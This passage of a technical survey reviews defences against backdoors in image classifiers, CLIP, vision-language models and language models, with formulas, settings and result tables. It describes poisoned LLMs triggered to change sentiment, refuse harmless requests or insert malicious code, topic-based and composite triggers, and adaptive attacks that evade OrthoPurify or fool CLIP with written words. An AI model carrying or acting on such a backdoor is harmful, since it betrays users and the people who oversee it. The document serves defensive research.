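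Lin and colleagues varied four of the choices, using only BadNets on CIFAR-10. With 20 unlearning steps, pruning between 5% and 25% of the neurons worked, though larger shares tended to need more steps. The default of 5% is at the bottom of this range. Values of λ between 0.4 and 0.8 were safe. Random labels drawn from at least five of the ten classes also worked, while fewer could fail. The same defaults for pruning and averaging succeeded on all sixteen pairs, which is better evidence for OTBR than a sweep on one attack. The ImageNet results show that this success doesn't extend to every dataset and network.

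Both methods take only seconds to run, so a defender could try dozens of settings, but choosing between the repaired models is difficult. A defender who has only the weights can't even reject models with poor accuracy, as one with a clean set could. They might not notice a failure as severe as CLP's on the WaNet model, where the repaired model gave almost every image the same label. A handful of ordinary, unlabelled photographs would have been enough to reveal it.

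## Can generated data or a second model replace the clean set?

CLP and OTBR need no real images, but they leave the defender with no data for checking the repaired model. Other defences try to replace the missing images. Some use the victim model to help generate inputs, and others use a second model trained on unrelated data. A defender who controls training can also look for clean examples inside the poisoned dataset. All of these approaches still require the defender to trust something, whether the victim's outputs, a generator, an outside model or an assumption about how poison behaves.

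### Images recovered from the victim

Model inversion recovers information about the training data from a trained model. It is better known as a threat to privacy. In its simplest form, the defender picks a class y and solves

min over x of L(f(x), y)

where f is the victim model, L is the classification loss and x is an image that starts as random values. The search changes the pixels until the model assigns the image to class y. Repeating it from different starting points gives a set of labelled images.

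With colour photographs, the search usually produces images that look like noise, because many meaningless patterns can score highly. For the attacker's target class, the search may also rebuild the trigger, and training on the result would strengthen the backdoor. GIC carries the same risk.

Newer inversion methods search only among realistic images. They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image and a discriminator D scores how real the image looks. The defender adjusts z instead of the pixels.

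Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, tested whether looking realistic is enough for generated images to replace clean ones. They recovered images from a backdoored traffic-sign model and used them in I-BAU, a defence that alternates between finding a harmful pattern and training the model to resist it. The better of two GANs produced signs that looked almost perfect. Even so, average attack success after the repair was more than ten times as high as with real images and varied widely between runs.

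### Two kinds of stability

Chen and colleagues trace the gap to two properties that real training images have and recovered ones often lack.

The first is stability to small changes in the image. I-BAU's search starts from a blank pattern. If a faint pattern can already change the model's answers on the recovered images, the search finds that pattern instead of the trigger, and the model learns to resist the wrong pattern. The patterns I-BAU found averaged 41.4 in size on real images but only 32.2 on images from the simpler GAN.

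The second is stability to small changes in the model. Recovered images, like other unfamiliar images, cause larger weight updates than training images do, and fine-tuning on them damages what the model has learned about its task.

Their method, FRED, adds a term for each property:

min over z of [ −D(G(z)) + a · L(f(G(z)), y) + b · ‖∇L‖₁ − c · cos( f(G(z)), f(G(z) + δ) ) ]

- The first term rewards images that look real to the discriminator.
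- The second rewards images that the victim assigns to class y.
- ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the victim's weights, and ‖·‖₁ adds up its absolute values. A small total means that the image exerts little pull on the weights.
- δ is one pattern that the defender adds to a whole batch of images, and cos measures how similar the victim's outputs are with and without it.
- a, b and c set how heavily the last three terms count.

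The defender updates δ to make the outputs less similar, then updates the images so that the outputs stay similar despite δ, and repeats both steps for 4,500 rounds. I-BAU then uses the finished images, labelled with the classes they were made for, in place of a clean set.

Each new term worked as Chen and colleagues intended. On a traffic-sign model with a square trigger, ordinary GAN inversion led to 86.5% clean accuracy and 10.1% attack success after the repair. Adding only the term for the weights raised accuracy to 92.7%. Adding both terms raised accuracy to 94.5% and lowered attack success to 5.9%.

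FRED adds its own settings to those of I-BAU. Chen and colleagues kept *a* at 1,000 and *c* at 10 in their main tests. For each task, they chose the *b* that gave the lowest combined loss, which a defender could do without measuring attack success. The defender also has to set two learning rates and the number of rounds, and train a GAN. Deciding when to stop I-BAU is also harder without real images.

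### Do recovered images contain the trigger?

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the triggers of four attacks and ran it on FRED's images, 100 for each class of traffic sign. It found no triggers, even after the team pushed the images directly towards poisoned versions of themselves. This suggests that the generator could not produce the triggers, since it had learned only from clean images.

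They also prove that a GAN at equilibrium, where neither of its networks can improve against the other, generates at most a negligible share of backdoored images. The proof assumes that backdoored images lie at least a fixed distance from all clean ones. Real GANs may not reach equilibrium, and a very faint trigger may not create that distance, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the proof.

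The defender therefore has to trust the GAN's training data, although a little contamination may do no harm. With 1% or 2% of that data poisoned by a faint trigger, the classifier still found no triggers in the recovered images. With 50% poisoned, it found triggers in 2% of them.

### Recovered images against real ones

The table shows results for I-BAU with different sets of images, averaged over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. The defender had 40 images per class on CIFAR-10 and 20 on GTSRB, except in the row for public images, which uses the GAN's full training set.

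| Images given to I-BAU | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92 / 97 | 97 / 100 |
| Real training images | 85 / 7 | 97 / 5 |
| Public images, labelled by the victim | 48 / 16 | 63 / 32 |
| Inversion without a GAN | 46 / 25 | 63 / 26 |
| Inversion with a GAN | 79 / 10 | 88 / 22 |
| FRED | 81 / 6 | 93 / 7 |

FRED removed about as much of the backdoor as real images did and lowered accuracy by about four more points. But 400 real images are a small clean set for CIFAR-10, and I-BAU lowered accuracy by seven points even with those. Against a square trigger on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94% to 71% with FRED and to 81% with real images.

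The Blended attack was the hardest to remove. It still worked 22% of the time on GTSRB after FRED, and 52% of the time on PubFig, a set of celebrity faces. With real images, it still worked 44% of the time on PubFig, so much of the failure there comes from I-BAU.

FRED does not need examples from the victim's task, but it needs public images of a similar kind. Chen and colleagues used Chinese traffic signs for GTSRB and other people's faces for PubFig. For a CIFAR-10 model with the Input-Aware attack, a GAN trained on Tiny ImageNet led to 89% accuracy and 2% attack success, compared with 80% and 24% for one trained on Caltech-256, a smaller collection of about 30,000 photographs. A defender with an unusual task, such as reading a rare type of medical scan, may find no suitable public collection.

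Recovered images can also supplement a very small clean set. On the same kind of CIFAR-10 model, using one real image per class gave 52% accuracy and 18% attack success. Adding 20 recovered images per class, with an extra term that matched their features to the real image, raised accuracy to 85% and cut attack success to 1%. These results were slightly better than those with 20 real images per class.

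### How data-free distillation passes on a backdoor

A defender can also distil the victim model into a new one, instead of making a dataset to repair it. BCU does this with unlabelled photographs. Data-free distillation replaces the photographs with a generator, trained to produce inputs on which the student's outputs differ from the teacher's. As the student is trained to remove these differences, the generator is trained to produce new ones, and the student gradually comes to match the teacher over a wide range of inputs.

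That range can include inputs with something like the trigger. If the student lacks the backdoor, those are the inputs on which it differs from the teacher, so the generator's training favours them. *DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested plain data-free distillation on models with many different patch triggers. The backdoor still worked on the students 50% of the time on average, and up to 98% for some triggers. Distilling with images recovered by model inversion gave similar results.

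Their own method, Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing (DHBE), adds a second generator that looks for triggers in the student:

max over G and P, min over S, of [ E‖T(G(z)) − S(G(z))‖₁ + λ · E‖S(x) − S(x + P(z))‖₁ ]

- T is the victim, which acts as the teacher and doesn't change, and S is the student.
- G turns random numbers z into inputs, and x is one of those inputs.
- P turns random numbers into small patches, which the defender places at random positions in x.
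- E is an average over the random numbers, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two sets of outputs.
- λ sets how heavily resistance to patches counts against imitation.

The student starts as a copy of the victim model, including its backdoor. In each round, the defender first updates the student three times to lower the total loss. The first term of this loss preserves performance on the ordinary task, and the second removes sensitivity to patches. The defender then updates G once to increase the student's disagreement with the teacher, and P once to find patches that change the student's answers more. No round requires real images or knowledge of the target class.

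The second term works only if triggers are small compared with the differences between classes. Yan and colleagues measure both by adding up how much each of an image's colour values changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two closest classes in CIFAR-10, cats and dogs, are about 283 apart. A 5 × 5 patch can change an image by at most 75. A pattern blended over the whole image at 20% strength could change it by up to 614, so the assumption may fail for Blended. P also produces only patches, and Yan and colleagues tested DHBE only against patch triggers.

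### DHBE's results and settings

Within that limit, DHBE did well. The table shows averages over nine backdoored CIFAR-10 models, one for each combination of three kinds of attack and three patch sizes. GDM is related to Neural Cleanse but reconstructs a family of triggers instead of one.

| Defence | What the defender had | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.95% | 87.31% |
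| NAD | 2,000 clean images | 90.62% | 3.60% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1,000 clean images and the target class | 93.43% | 19.66% |
| GDM | 1,000 clean images and the target class | 94.19% | 0.27% |
| DHBE | The victim model | 94.27% | 1.59% |

DHBE lowered accuracy more on harder datasets. On Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy fell by 2.0 points for a 3 × 3 trigger and 4.2 points for a 5 × 5 trigger, while attack success stayed below 3%.

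Yan and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get round weak repairs by stamping the same trigger on the image several times. Averaged over three BadNets models, attack success after NAD was 3.6% with one trigger, 40.1% with four and 62.2% with nine. After DHBE, it was 0.05%, 0.28% and 1.20%. A model can therefore have a low attack success rate with a single trigger and still contain a weakened backdoor.

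The loss has one setting, λ, which Yan and colleagues kept at 0.1 throughout. In a test with one BadNets trigger, any value from 0.01 to 0.2 worked, and so did a wide range of learning rates. The whole procedure has more settings than fine-tuning, including the size and strength of the patches, the design of both generators, their learning rates and the training length. The patch size matters most to a defender who doesn't know the attack. In one test of different sizes, 7 × 7 patches removed all the triggers and lowered accuracy by about one point.

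DHBE has more settings than the methods it replaces, but the ones that Yan and colleagues varied needed less precise tuning. It takes about six hours on one graphics card, compared with seconds for CLP, so trying many values is slow. The defender has to assume that the victim model's outputs on artificial inputs contain enough information about the ordinary task, and that the trigger is a small patch.

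### Checking the victim with an outside model

A defender can also leave the victim model unchanged and check its predictions. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, describes PRISM, a defence that runs every incoming image through both the victim model and a vision-language model, usually CLIP. CLIP turns images and phrases into lists of numbers that are close together when the image fits the phrase, so it can score an image against class descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" without task-specific training.

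A triggered photograph of a dog may make the victim answer "airplane", but CLIP should still give "airplane" a low score. PRISM measures this with

Δ = exp( S(ŷ) − max over k ≠ ŷ of S(k) )

where ŷ is the victim's answer and S(k) is the outside model's score for class k. A small Δ means that another class fits the image much better. If Δ is above a threshold, PRISM keeps the victim's answer. Otherwise it uses the outside model's answer.

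CLIP knows some tasks poorly, so S combines two scores in equal parts. One compares the image with the class name. The other compares it with a prototype, which is the average of CLIP's numbers for earlier images that PRISM accepted in that class. The threshold also adapts to the stream of images. For each class, it is

τ = μ + [ ζ + (γ / 6) · (ζ² − 1) ] · σ

Here μ, σ and γ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) of Δ over accepted images, and ζ is a setting that defaults to −2. With this default, the threshold is two standard deviations below the mean if the values are symmetrical (γ = 0), and one and a half below if γ is 1.

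PRISM had the following results against eleven attacks on each dataset. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Victim alone | 92.0 / 96.4 | 98.0 / 79.0 |
| CLIP alone | 86.7 / 0.4 | 25.1 / 0.1 |
| Average of both models' scores | 94.7 / 75.7 | 91.2 / 28.8 |
| PRISM | 93.2 / 0.8 | 93.4 / 3.6 |

On CIFAR-10, PRISM nearly eliminated the attacks and slightly raised accuracy. It also worked on GTSRB, where CLIP alone classified only a quarter of the signs correctly. An auditor can detect that an image fits the victim's answer badly without identifying the right answer, and the prototypes give it information about what the signs look like. In a test without updating from the stream, attack success on GTSRB averaged 23.7%.

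The prototypes also make PRISM partly dependent on the victim again, because it builds them from the victim's answers. An attacker might try to corrupt them by sending triggered images first. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested this with a first batch of only triggered images and a stream that was half poisoned. Attack success rose to at most 10.9%, because the class names still guided the check before any prototypes existed.

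### When the auditor is ignorant or compromised

The outside model can be wrong in the same way as the victim. Xu, Yang and colleagues tested this by putting backdoors into both models. A backdoor in CLIP with a different trigger left attack success at 0.8%, and one with the same trigger but a different target left it at zero. When both the trigger and the target matched, the attack succeeded every time. An attacker who controls only the victim would find this hard to arrange, but it would be easier if both models came from the same supplier.

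An attacker can also mislead a clean auditor through the image. CLIP responds to written words, so Xu, Yang and colleagues wrote "Plane" in red in the corner of photographs. CLIP alone then gave the attacker's answer 60.1% of the time, and the attack succeeded 15.6% of the time with PRISM.

For specialised tasks, defenders may have to choose between a second model they can trust and one trained for the domain. On tissue images, PRISM with CLIP reduced attack success from 98.3% to 3.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 87.9%. Using QuiltNet, a vision-language model for pathology, kept accuracy at 96.4%, but the researchers had given QuiltNet the same backdoor as the victim, and the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time. They then used CLIP to check QuiltNet, and the checked QuiltNet to check the victim. This gave 95.8% accuracy and 4.5% attack success, so a weaker model known to be clean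 can make a stronger but suspect one usable.

PRISM has no pruning threshold or repair schedule, but the defender must choose the outside model, the wording of the class names, the balance between names and prototypes, a warm-up period and ζ. In one comparison, a ζ of −2 gave the best results on all the datasets. Without the correction for skewness, the best value was −2 on one dataset and −3 on another. The defender can at least see how often PRISM rejects the victim's answers. It wrongly rejected 5.8% of the victim's correct answers on CIFAR-10 and 6.8% on GTSRB.

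PRISM with CLIP takes 12.5 milliseconds per image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Unlike a repair, which is done once, this check has to run for as long as the model is in use, and it leaves the backdoor in the model.

### Rebuilding each input

Another way to protect an unrepaired model is to clean the images before they reach it. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, do this in three steps:

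1. An image-tagging model extracts tags, such as "church" and "tower", and a more detailed list of features from the incoming image.
2. A transformation such as blurring disrupts any trigger, along with much of the fine detail.
3. An image generator based on Stable Diffusion restores the blurred image, guided by its remaining structure, the tags and the features.

The victim then classifies the restored image. The defender needs no access to the victim's weights and doesn't have to decide which images are suspicious, because every image goes through the same process.

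Besides attack success, Yu and colleagues measured poison accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their correct class after the treatment. The figures below are percentages averaged over five attacks. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after | Poison accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
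| CIFAR-10 | 89.4 | 86.3 | 1.2 | 85.0 |
| GTSRB | 98.1 | 90.8 | 2.4 | 85.8 |
| Imagenette | 86.2 | 83.7 | 3.2 | 82.6 |

ZIP, an earlier method that also restores images with a diffusion model, left clean accuracy at 75.7% and poison accuracy at 71.7% on CIFAR-10. SemPurify's worst result for clean accuracy was on the GTSRB model with WaNet, where accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.6%. Small details distinguish many traffic signs, and a restored image can look plausible but get those details wrong.

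In a test on Imagenette with BadNets, guidance from tags alone reduced attack success to 0.2%, but clean accuracy was only 68.8%. Guidance from the detailed features alone gave 1.1% attack success and 83.2% clean accuracy, and adding the tags barely changed either figure. One likely reason for this trade-off is that the features come from the image before blurring, so they preserve more of everything, possibly including traces of the trigger. The tags helped more when the trigger was a faint cartoon elephant. In that case, adding them to the features raised clean accuracy from 73.4% to 79.4%.

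SemPurify takes about half a second per image and uses 5.8 gigabytes of memory on an A100. It is roughly twice as fast as ZIP but about 40 times slower than PRISM's reported speed on the same kind of processor. Yu and colleagues used an existing restoration model without further training, so the defender doesn't have to fit it to a new task but still has to set the strength of the blurring and the restoration. Stronger blurring should remove more of the trigger but leaves more of the image for the model to fill in, and the defender can't measure either effect without labelled images.

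Yu and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the tagging model. The generator must be equally trustworthy, since it produces every image that the victim receives. The tagging model must also be able to describe the subject, and the generator must be able to redraw it.

### Training on the poisoned dataset

A defender who controls training has another option, because most of a poisoned dataset is usually clean. *Mellivora Capensis* (Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes MeCa, a method that uses the whole training set but needs no auxiliary data, such as a separate clean set, and no estimate of the poisoning rate.

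MeCa relies on poisoned images being harder to disturb. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, then replaces a randomly placed patch of each image with a pattern that the model's own slopes suggest will raise its loss. For image x and its altered version x′, the score is

KL( f(x), f(x′) )

which measures how much the model's class probabilities change. As with STRIP, a trigger should keep them nearly the same.

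The scores of clean and poisoned images overlap, so MeCa separates the two gradually, in rounds. It takes the images with the largest changes, which are probably clean, makes the model unlearn them, and trains it again on the rest. Each round treats more images as clean. The model gradually forgets the ordinary task while its backdoor gets stronger. At the end, the images it misclassifies are presumably clean, and the defender trains a new model on them. The new model can also relabel the suspected poison so that those images can still be used.

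Pu and colleagues offer a proof that poisoned images resist disturbance, but it treats the network as a simpler kind of model and applies as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones. Their main experiments used a poisoning rate of 5%, so the support for the method at realistic rates comes from the results. These are averages over five attacks, before any relabelling:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, MeCa | Attack success, MeCa |
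|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 59.0% | 0.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.8% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | 94.1% | 70.2% | 0.0% |

Pu and colleagues call the accuracy loss negligible, which fits the first three datasets but not Imagenette, where it was 24 points. All seven other defences lost even more there, including fine-tuning at a low learning rate, so part of the drop may come from how the team ran the comparison. Imagenette also has fewer than 10,000 training images, so each wrongly discarded image hurts accuracy more.

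Unlike ABL and Spectral Signatures, MeCa does not need a guess at the poisoning rate, but the defender must set the size and strength of the patch, how quickly the share of supposedly clean images grows, and how long each stage of training lasts. If the dataset contains no poison, the images left at the end are just those that are hardest to disturb, and MeCa may discard useful examples for no benefit.

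## Do language and vision-language models change the problem?

A language model writes text instead of picking one answer from a fixed list as an image classifier does, so an attacker has many more kinds of misbehaviour to choose from. *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) studies three: changing the sentiment of a reply, refusing harmless requests and inserting malicious code. Vision-language models that answer questions about images also reply in text, so attackers can target them in similar ways.

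Open-ended output rules out some defences built for classifiers. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger class by class, but a chatbot has no list of classes. Text also makes the search harder, because a defender can adjust a pixel slightly but not a word. Some attacks don't have a fixed trigger phrase. In Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), the trigger is a topic, such as a particular politician, and any question about it makes the model behave as if the prompt contained a hidden instruction. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words across different parts of the prompt and works only when all of them are present.

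Defenders seldom have the training data, and a general-purpose model has no single task from which to draw a 5% sample. But many downloadable models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. A defender can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's to see exactly how fine-tuning changed them.

The phrase "clean reference" can therefore mean either clean text here or a clean model to compare with the suspect one. A defence that needs no clean model may still need clean text.

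### Where a language model stores a backdoor

A language model is a stack of blocks. In each block, attention passes information between words, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes the result at each position separately. Li and Kim planted a backdoor in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. They then undid parts of the change this made to the model's weights to see which parts mattered to the backdoor.

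Li and Kim found that the backdoor survived when they undid all the changes to attention, but disappeared when they undid all the changes to the MLPs. To remove it, they had to undo the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive blocks, or only four to six if they also undid the attention changes. The backdoor still worked when they moved the MLP changes to different blocks. They conclude that many MLPs redundantly store the link between trigger and behaviour, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

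They also argue that a single altered block can activate the backdoor. This is hard to reconcile with the twelve-block result, because undoing twelve blocks still leaves twenty altered. Either way, a defender can't expect to find this kind of backdoor in a few neurons of one layer, as Fine-Pruning does in image classifiers.

### Planting new backdoors to find an old one

Li and Kim plant their own backdoors in copies of the suspect model and look for the channels that change most, rather than searching for the attacker's trigger. They assume that the attacker's backdoor uses the same channels.

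The defender makes six pairs of models, all starting from the suspect one. In each pair, one model trains on clean instructions and answers. The other trains on the same examples plus copies with an invented trigger and behaviour, such as "PurpleWolf" and an insult. The triggers, behaviours and clean examples differ from pair to pair. For pair i, the defender calculates

Δᵢ = weights of the backdoored model − weights of the clean model

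Both models inherit the attacker's backdoor and learn from the same clean text, so the subtraction largely cancels those effects. What remains is mostly the effect of planting the new backdoor. Each channel j in the MLPs then gets a score:

score(j) = average over i of ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ + λ · average over pairs i < l of max(0, cos(Δᵢⱼ, Δₗⱼ))

- Δᵢⱼ is the part of Δᵢ that belongs to channel j, and ‖Δᵢⱼ‖ is its size.
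- cos measures how closely two changes point in the same direction. Opposite directions count as zero.
- λ sets how much agreement between the variants counts, and is 0.01 in the experiments.

Li and Kim call the highest-scoring channels the backdoor signature. The defender resets the weights of these channels in the suspect model to random values, then fine-tunes the model for five passes over about 200 clean examples to restore fluent answers.

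Li and Kim also tested a defender who can change only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that stores the changes from fine-tuning. This defender sets the chosen parts of the adapter to zero instead of resetting them.

The method uses a fair amount of data. It trains the six pairs on examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and needs the 200 clean examples for the final fine-tuning. But the defender doesn't need the attacker's trigger, the victim's original training data or a separately trained clean model.

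The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over five attacks. The third column gives the best result among the five rival defences when the defender could change the whole model.

| Model and behaviour | Before | Best rival | Signature, whole model | Signature, adapter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 28.2 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 13B, sentiment | 52.4 | 17.9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| 7B, refusal | 82.0 | 43.6 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
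| 13B, refusal | 87.7 | 61.8 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

The refusal results are a better test than the sentiment results, because two of the five sentiment attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time before any defence, which lowers the sentiment averages. On the larger model, refusal attacks still succeeded about a quarter of the time after a repair of the whole model.

Li and Kim measured the repair's effect on ordinary performance with ten question sets and MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10. For the 7B model with a BadNets sentiment backdoor, the MT-Bench score rose from 3.52 to 5.68 after the repair, compared with 6.27 for a clean model. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 5.76, so the improvement probably came from the extra training.

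The evidence for a shared signature is mixed. In a test on refusal, using six pairs of models instead of one cut attack success from 40.9% to 10.7%, so the extra variants clearly helped. But the term for agreement between variants contributed little. Attack success was 10.3% when channels were ranked only by the size of their changes, and 77.0% when they were ranked only by agreement. Combining the two mainly preserved slightly more accuracy.

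The share of channels to remove also varied by model. When repairing the whole model, Li and Kim reset 3% of MLP channels in the 7B model and 8% in the 13B one. In the adapter-only case, they zeroed 35% and 40% of the MLP changes. For Mistral-7B, they also allowed changes to attention. A defender with a different model would have to choose these shares again.

### Gathering, diluting and subtracting

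Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, also plant known backdoors in a compromised model. They found that the new and old backdoors gathered in the same region of the model's internal activity. Their method, Locphylax, plants known backdoors to produce this effect, then fine-tunes the model to give normal answers again, which should weaken the unknown backdoor along with the known ones.

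After Locphylax was applied, attacks succeeded 4.41% of the time on average, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger but does need examples, because both stages involve training.

In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues consider a defender with much better data. This defender sent a base model and a dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning, and still has both when a backdoored model comes back. The defender trains a LoRA adapter on the base model using 5% to 10% of the clean examples, then merges the resulting clean model with the backdoored one to dilute the backdoor.

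Lethe also adds neutral definitions of keywords to each prompt, taken from a dictionary-like source. For a question about AI in education, it would add explanations of "AI" and "education". The extra text is meant to draw the model's attention away from a trigger, but the defender has to keep adding it for as long as the model is in use. Chen, Sun and colleagues tested Lethe on five language models against eight attacks and report that it reduced attack success by up to 98%.

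Much of the same team later developed ProtoPurify (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Plato's Form*). The defender does most of the work before receiving the suspect model, training pairs of clean and backdoored versions of the public base model on public datasets, using several known attacks. As in Li and Kim's method, subtracting one model in a pair from the other shows what the backdoor changed. A prototype is the average of these differences for one dataset.

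When a suspect model arrives, the defender subtracts the base model's weights from it and picks the prototype most similar to the result. Early layers mostly handle basic features of language, so the defender leaves them alone and starts at the layer where the similarity rises sharply. From there on, ProtoPurify splits the change in each weight matrix into simpler components:

ΔW = Σᵢ λᵢ · aᵢ · bᵢᵀ

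Here λᵢ is the strength of component i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the directions that define it. Each component gets a score for how strongly it matches the corresponding part of the prototype, ΔP:

cᵢ = | ⟨ΔP, aᵢ · bᵢᵀ⟩ |

The angle brackets denote multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the results. If cᵢ is at least η standard deviations above the average for that matrix, the defender multiplies λᵢ by 1 − α. Setting α to 1 removes the component. In tests on two datasets, α values between 0.9 and 1 worked well, but accuracy collapsed when α exceeded 1.

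The repair takes 5 to 10 minutes per model and uses no examples from the victim's task. The abstract reports attack success below 10% and an accuracy loss under 3%, but the full results do not consistently meet either figure. Across five classification datasets, four attacks and two models (Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B), attack success stayed above 10% in 24 of 40 cases and reached 33.1% in the worst case. Llama's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 86.1% on one emotion dataset with the VPI attack.

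The results on generated text were better, with attack success between 6% and 9% for three attacks on both models, even though the prototypes came from classification tasks. Two of these attacks, DTBA and AutoPoison, were not among the four in the classification tests, which suggests that the prototypes aren't tied to one kind of trigger.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also retested Lethe in this study. Against BadNets on a dataset of paired questions, Lethe left attack success at 85.8% on Llama and 82.9% on Mistral, while ProtoPurify left it at 17.7% and 13.2%. Lethe did better in some other cases, but its largest published reduction clearly isn't typical.

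### Removing a few directions from a vision-language model

Many vision-language models connect an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter, and users often fine-tune only the adapter. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared adapters fine-tuned with and without poisoned data. Most of the main directions in which the weights had changed were similar in both, but a few in the backdoored adapter were almost at right angles to those in the clean one.

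Their method, OrthoPurify, removes these unusual directions. The defender doesn't have a clean fine-tuned adapter, so they make a rough substitute by training the public pretrained adapter for eight steps on 64 clean examples. Two steps were enough to find nearly the same directions as a fully trained clean adapter would.

For each weight matrix, the defender takes the k main directions of change in the suspect adapter and in the substitute, then calculates the angles between the two sets:

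V_sᵀ · V_r = P · diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ) · Qᵀ

W_new = W_s − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

- V_s and V_r contain the main directions for the suspect adapter and the substitute.
- θ₁ to θₖ are the angles. A small angle means that both adapters changed in that direction.
- P and Q are rotations that match the directions in one set with the closest ones in the other.
- W_s is the suspect weight matrix, and ΔW is its difference from the pretrained one.
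- D contains the suspect adapter's directions whose angles are above a threshold.

Suppose the suspect adapter's two main directions are the first and third axes of a three-dimensional space, and the substitute's are the first and second. The angles are 0° and 90°, so D contains only the third axis. A row (4, 0, 3) of ΔW becomes (4, 0, 0). The defender keeps the change that both adapters share and removes the one found only in the suspect.

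Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify on LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with two tasks and six attacks. It reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 cases. CLP, the data-free pruning method, left attack success above 93% in every test on Qwen3-VL and between 1% and 94% on LLaVA.

OrthoPurify usually preserved ordinary performance, but on LLaVA with the VLOOD attack, the question-answering score fell from 70.2 to 61.4. Yang and colleagues also applied the repair to four models that had no backdoor. Three improved, while LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9.

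### Choosing OrthoPurify's settings

OrthoPurify has three settings: the number of directions k (10 by default), the angle threshold (50°) and the number of training steps for the substitute adapter (8). In tests with four attacks on LLaVA, attack success was 0% at every threshold from 30° to 70°. It was also 0% after a single training step, though ordinary performance needed at least two steps to stabilise. The number of directions mattered most. With k = 3, several attacks still often succeeded, but with k = 10 or more, none did.

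Yang and colleagues propose a way to choose the settings without any triggered examples:

1. Start with k = 10 and measure performance on held-out clean examples.
2. If performance drops noticeably, lower k until it recovers, and keep the largest k that preserves performance.
3. Leave the threshold at 50°, or lower it while watching clean performance if the attacker may know about the defence.
4. Train the substitute adapter for eight steps.

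A real defender can follow this procedure, unlike oracle selection. However, the starting values come from experiments where the researchers could measure attack success. Lowering k also makes it more likely that part of the backdoor survives, and the defender can't detect this from clean performance. Ten directions worked in all the main experiments, so those experiments provide little evidence about how well the second step works.

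An attacker who knows the defence can make the third step matter. Yang and colleagues trained backdoors with a penalty for changing the weights in directions that the substitute adapter doesn't use. With moderate penalties, the attack still worked more than 91% of the time after OrthoPurify at its default 50° threshold. It worked up to 25% of the time at 30° and never at 20°. At 20°, caption scores, which were about 120 for the undefended models, changed by between −9 and +5 points.

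The wide safe range from 30° to 70° therefore applies only to attackers who don't adapt to the defence. A defender who keeps the default because clean performance looks good could miss this attack. Choosing the lowest threshold that preserves performance is safer, but may reduce accuracy somewhat on models that don't need a threshold that low.

The source of the clean examples affected the repaired model's performance more than it affected backdoor removal. When Yang and colleagues replaced matching examples with different photographs, much shorter captions or examples from another task, attack success remained 0% for both attacks they tested. With BadNets, however, the caption score after the repair was 112 to 119, compared with 126 for matching examples.

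### How much clean data CLIP needs

CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker's target may not be among the descriptions that a defender thinks to check. Some defences try to identify the target before repairing the model, and a mistake can make the repair fail. In *GARD*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested one such method, InverTune, on a backdoor whose target was "banana". When the trigger was spread over the whole image, InverTune misidentified the target as "screen", and the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. When the researchers gave it the correct target, the success rate fell to 3.5%.

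GARD defends CLIP without looking for the target or reconstructing the trigger. For each clean image, it searches for a faint change to the whole image and a small patch that each move CLIP's internal representation as far as possible from its original position. It then trains CLIP to return the altered images to that position and to keep matching clean images with their descriptions. The whole-image change helps against triggers spread over the image, and the patch helps against local ones.

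With 20,000 clean labelled images, GARD reduced attack success to below 1% for six attacks on two versions of CLIP. It didn't need examples of the attacker's target class. Wang, Cai and colleagues removed all 20 images of that class and tested GARD against BadCLIP, an attack that uses an optimised patch. Attack success was 0.03%, compared with 0.82% with the full set, and accuracy fell by one point.

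GARD needs a large and very clean dataset. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for BadCLIP and for BadVision, whose faint trigger covers the whole image.

| Clean images | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 87.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.8 | 61.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 15.9 |
| 20,000 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

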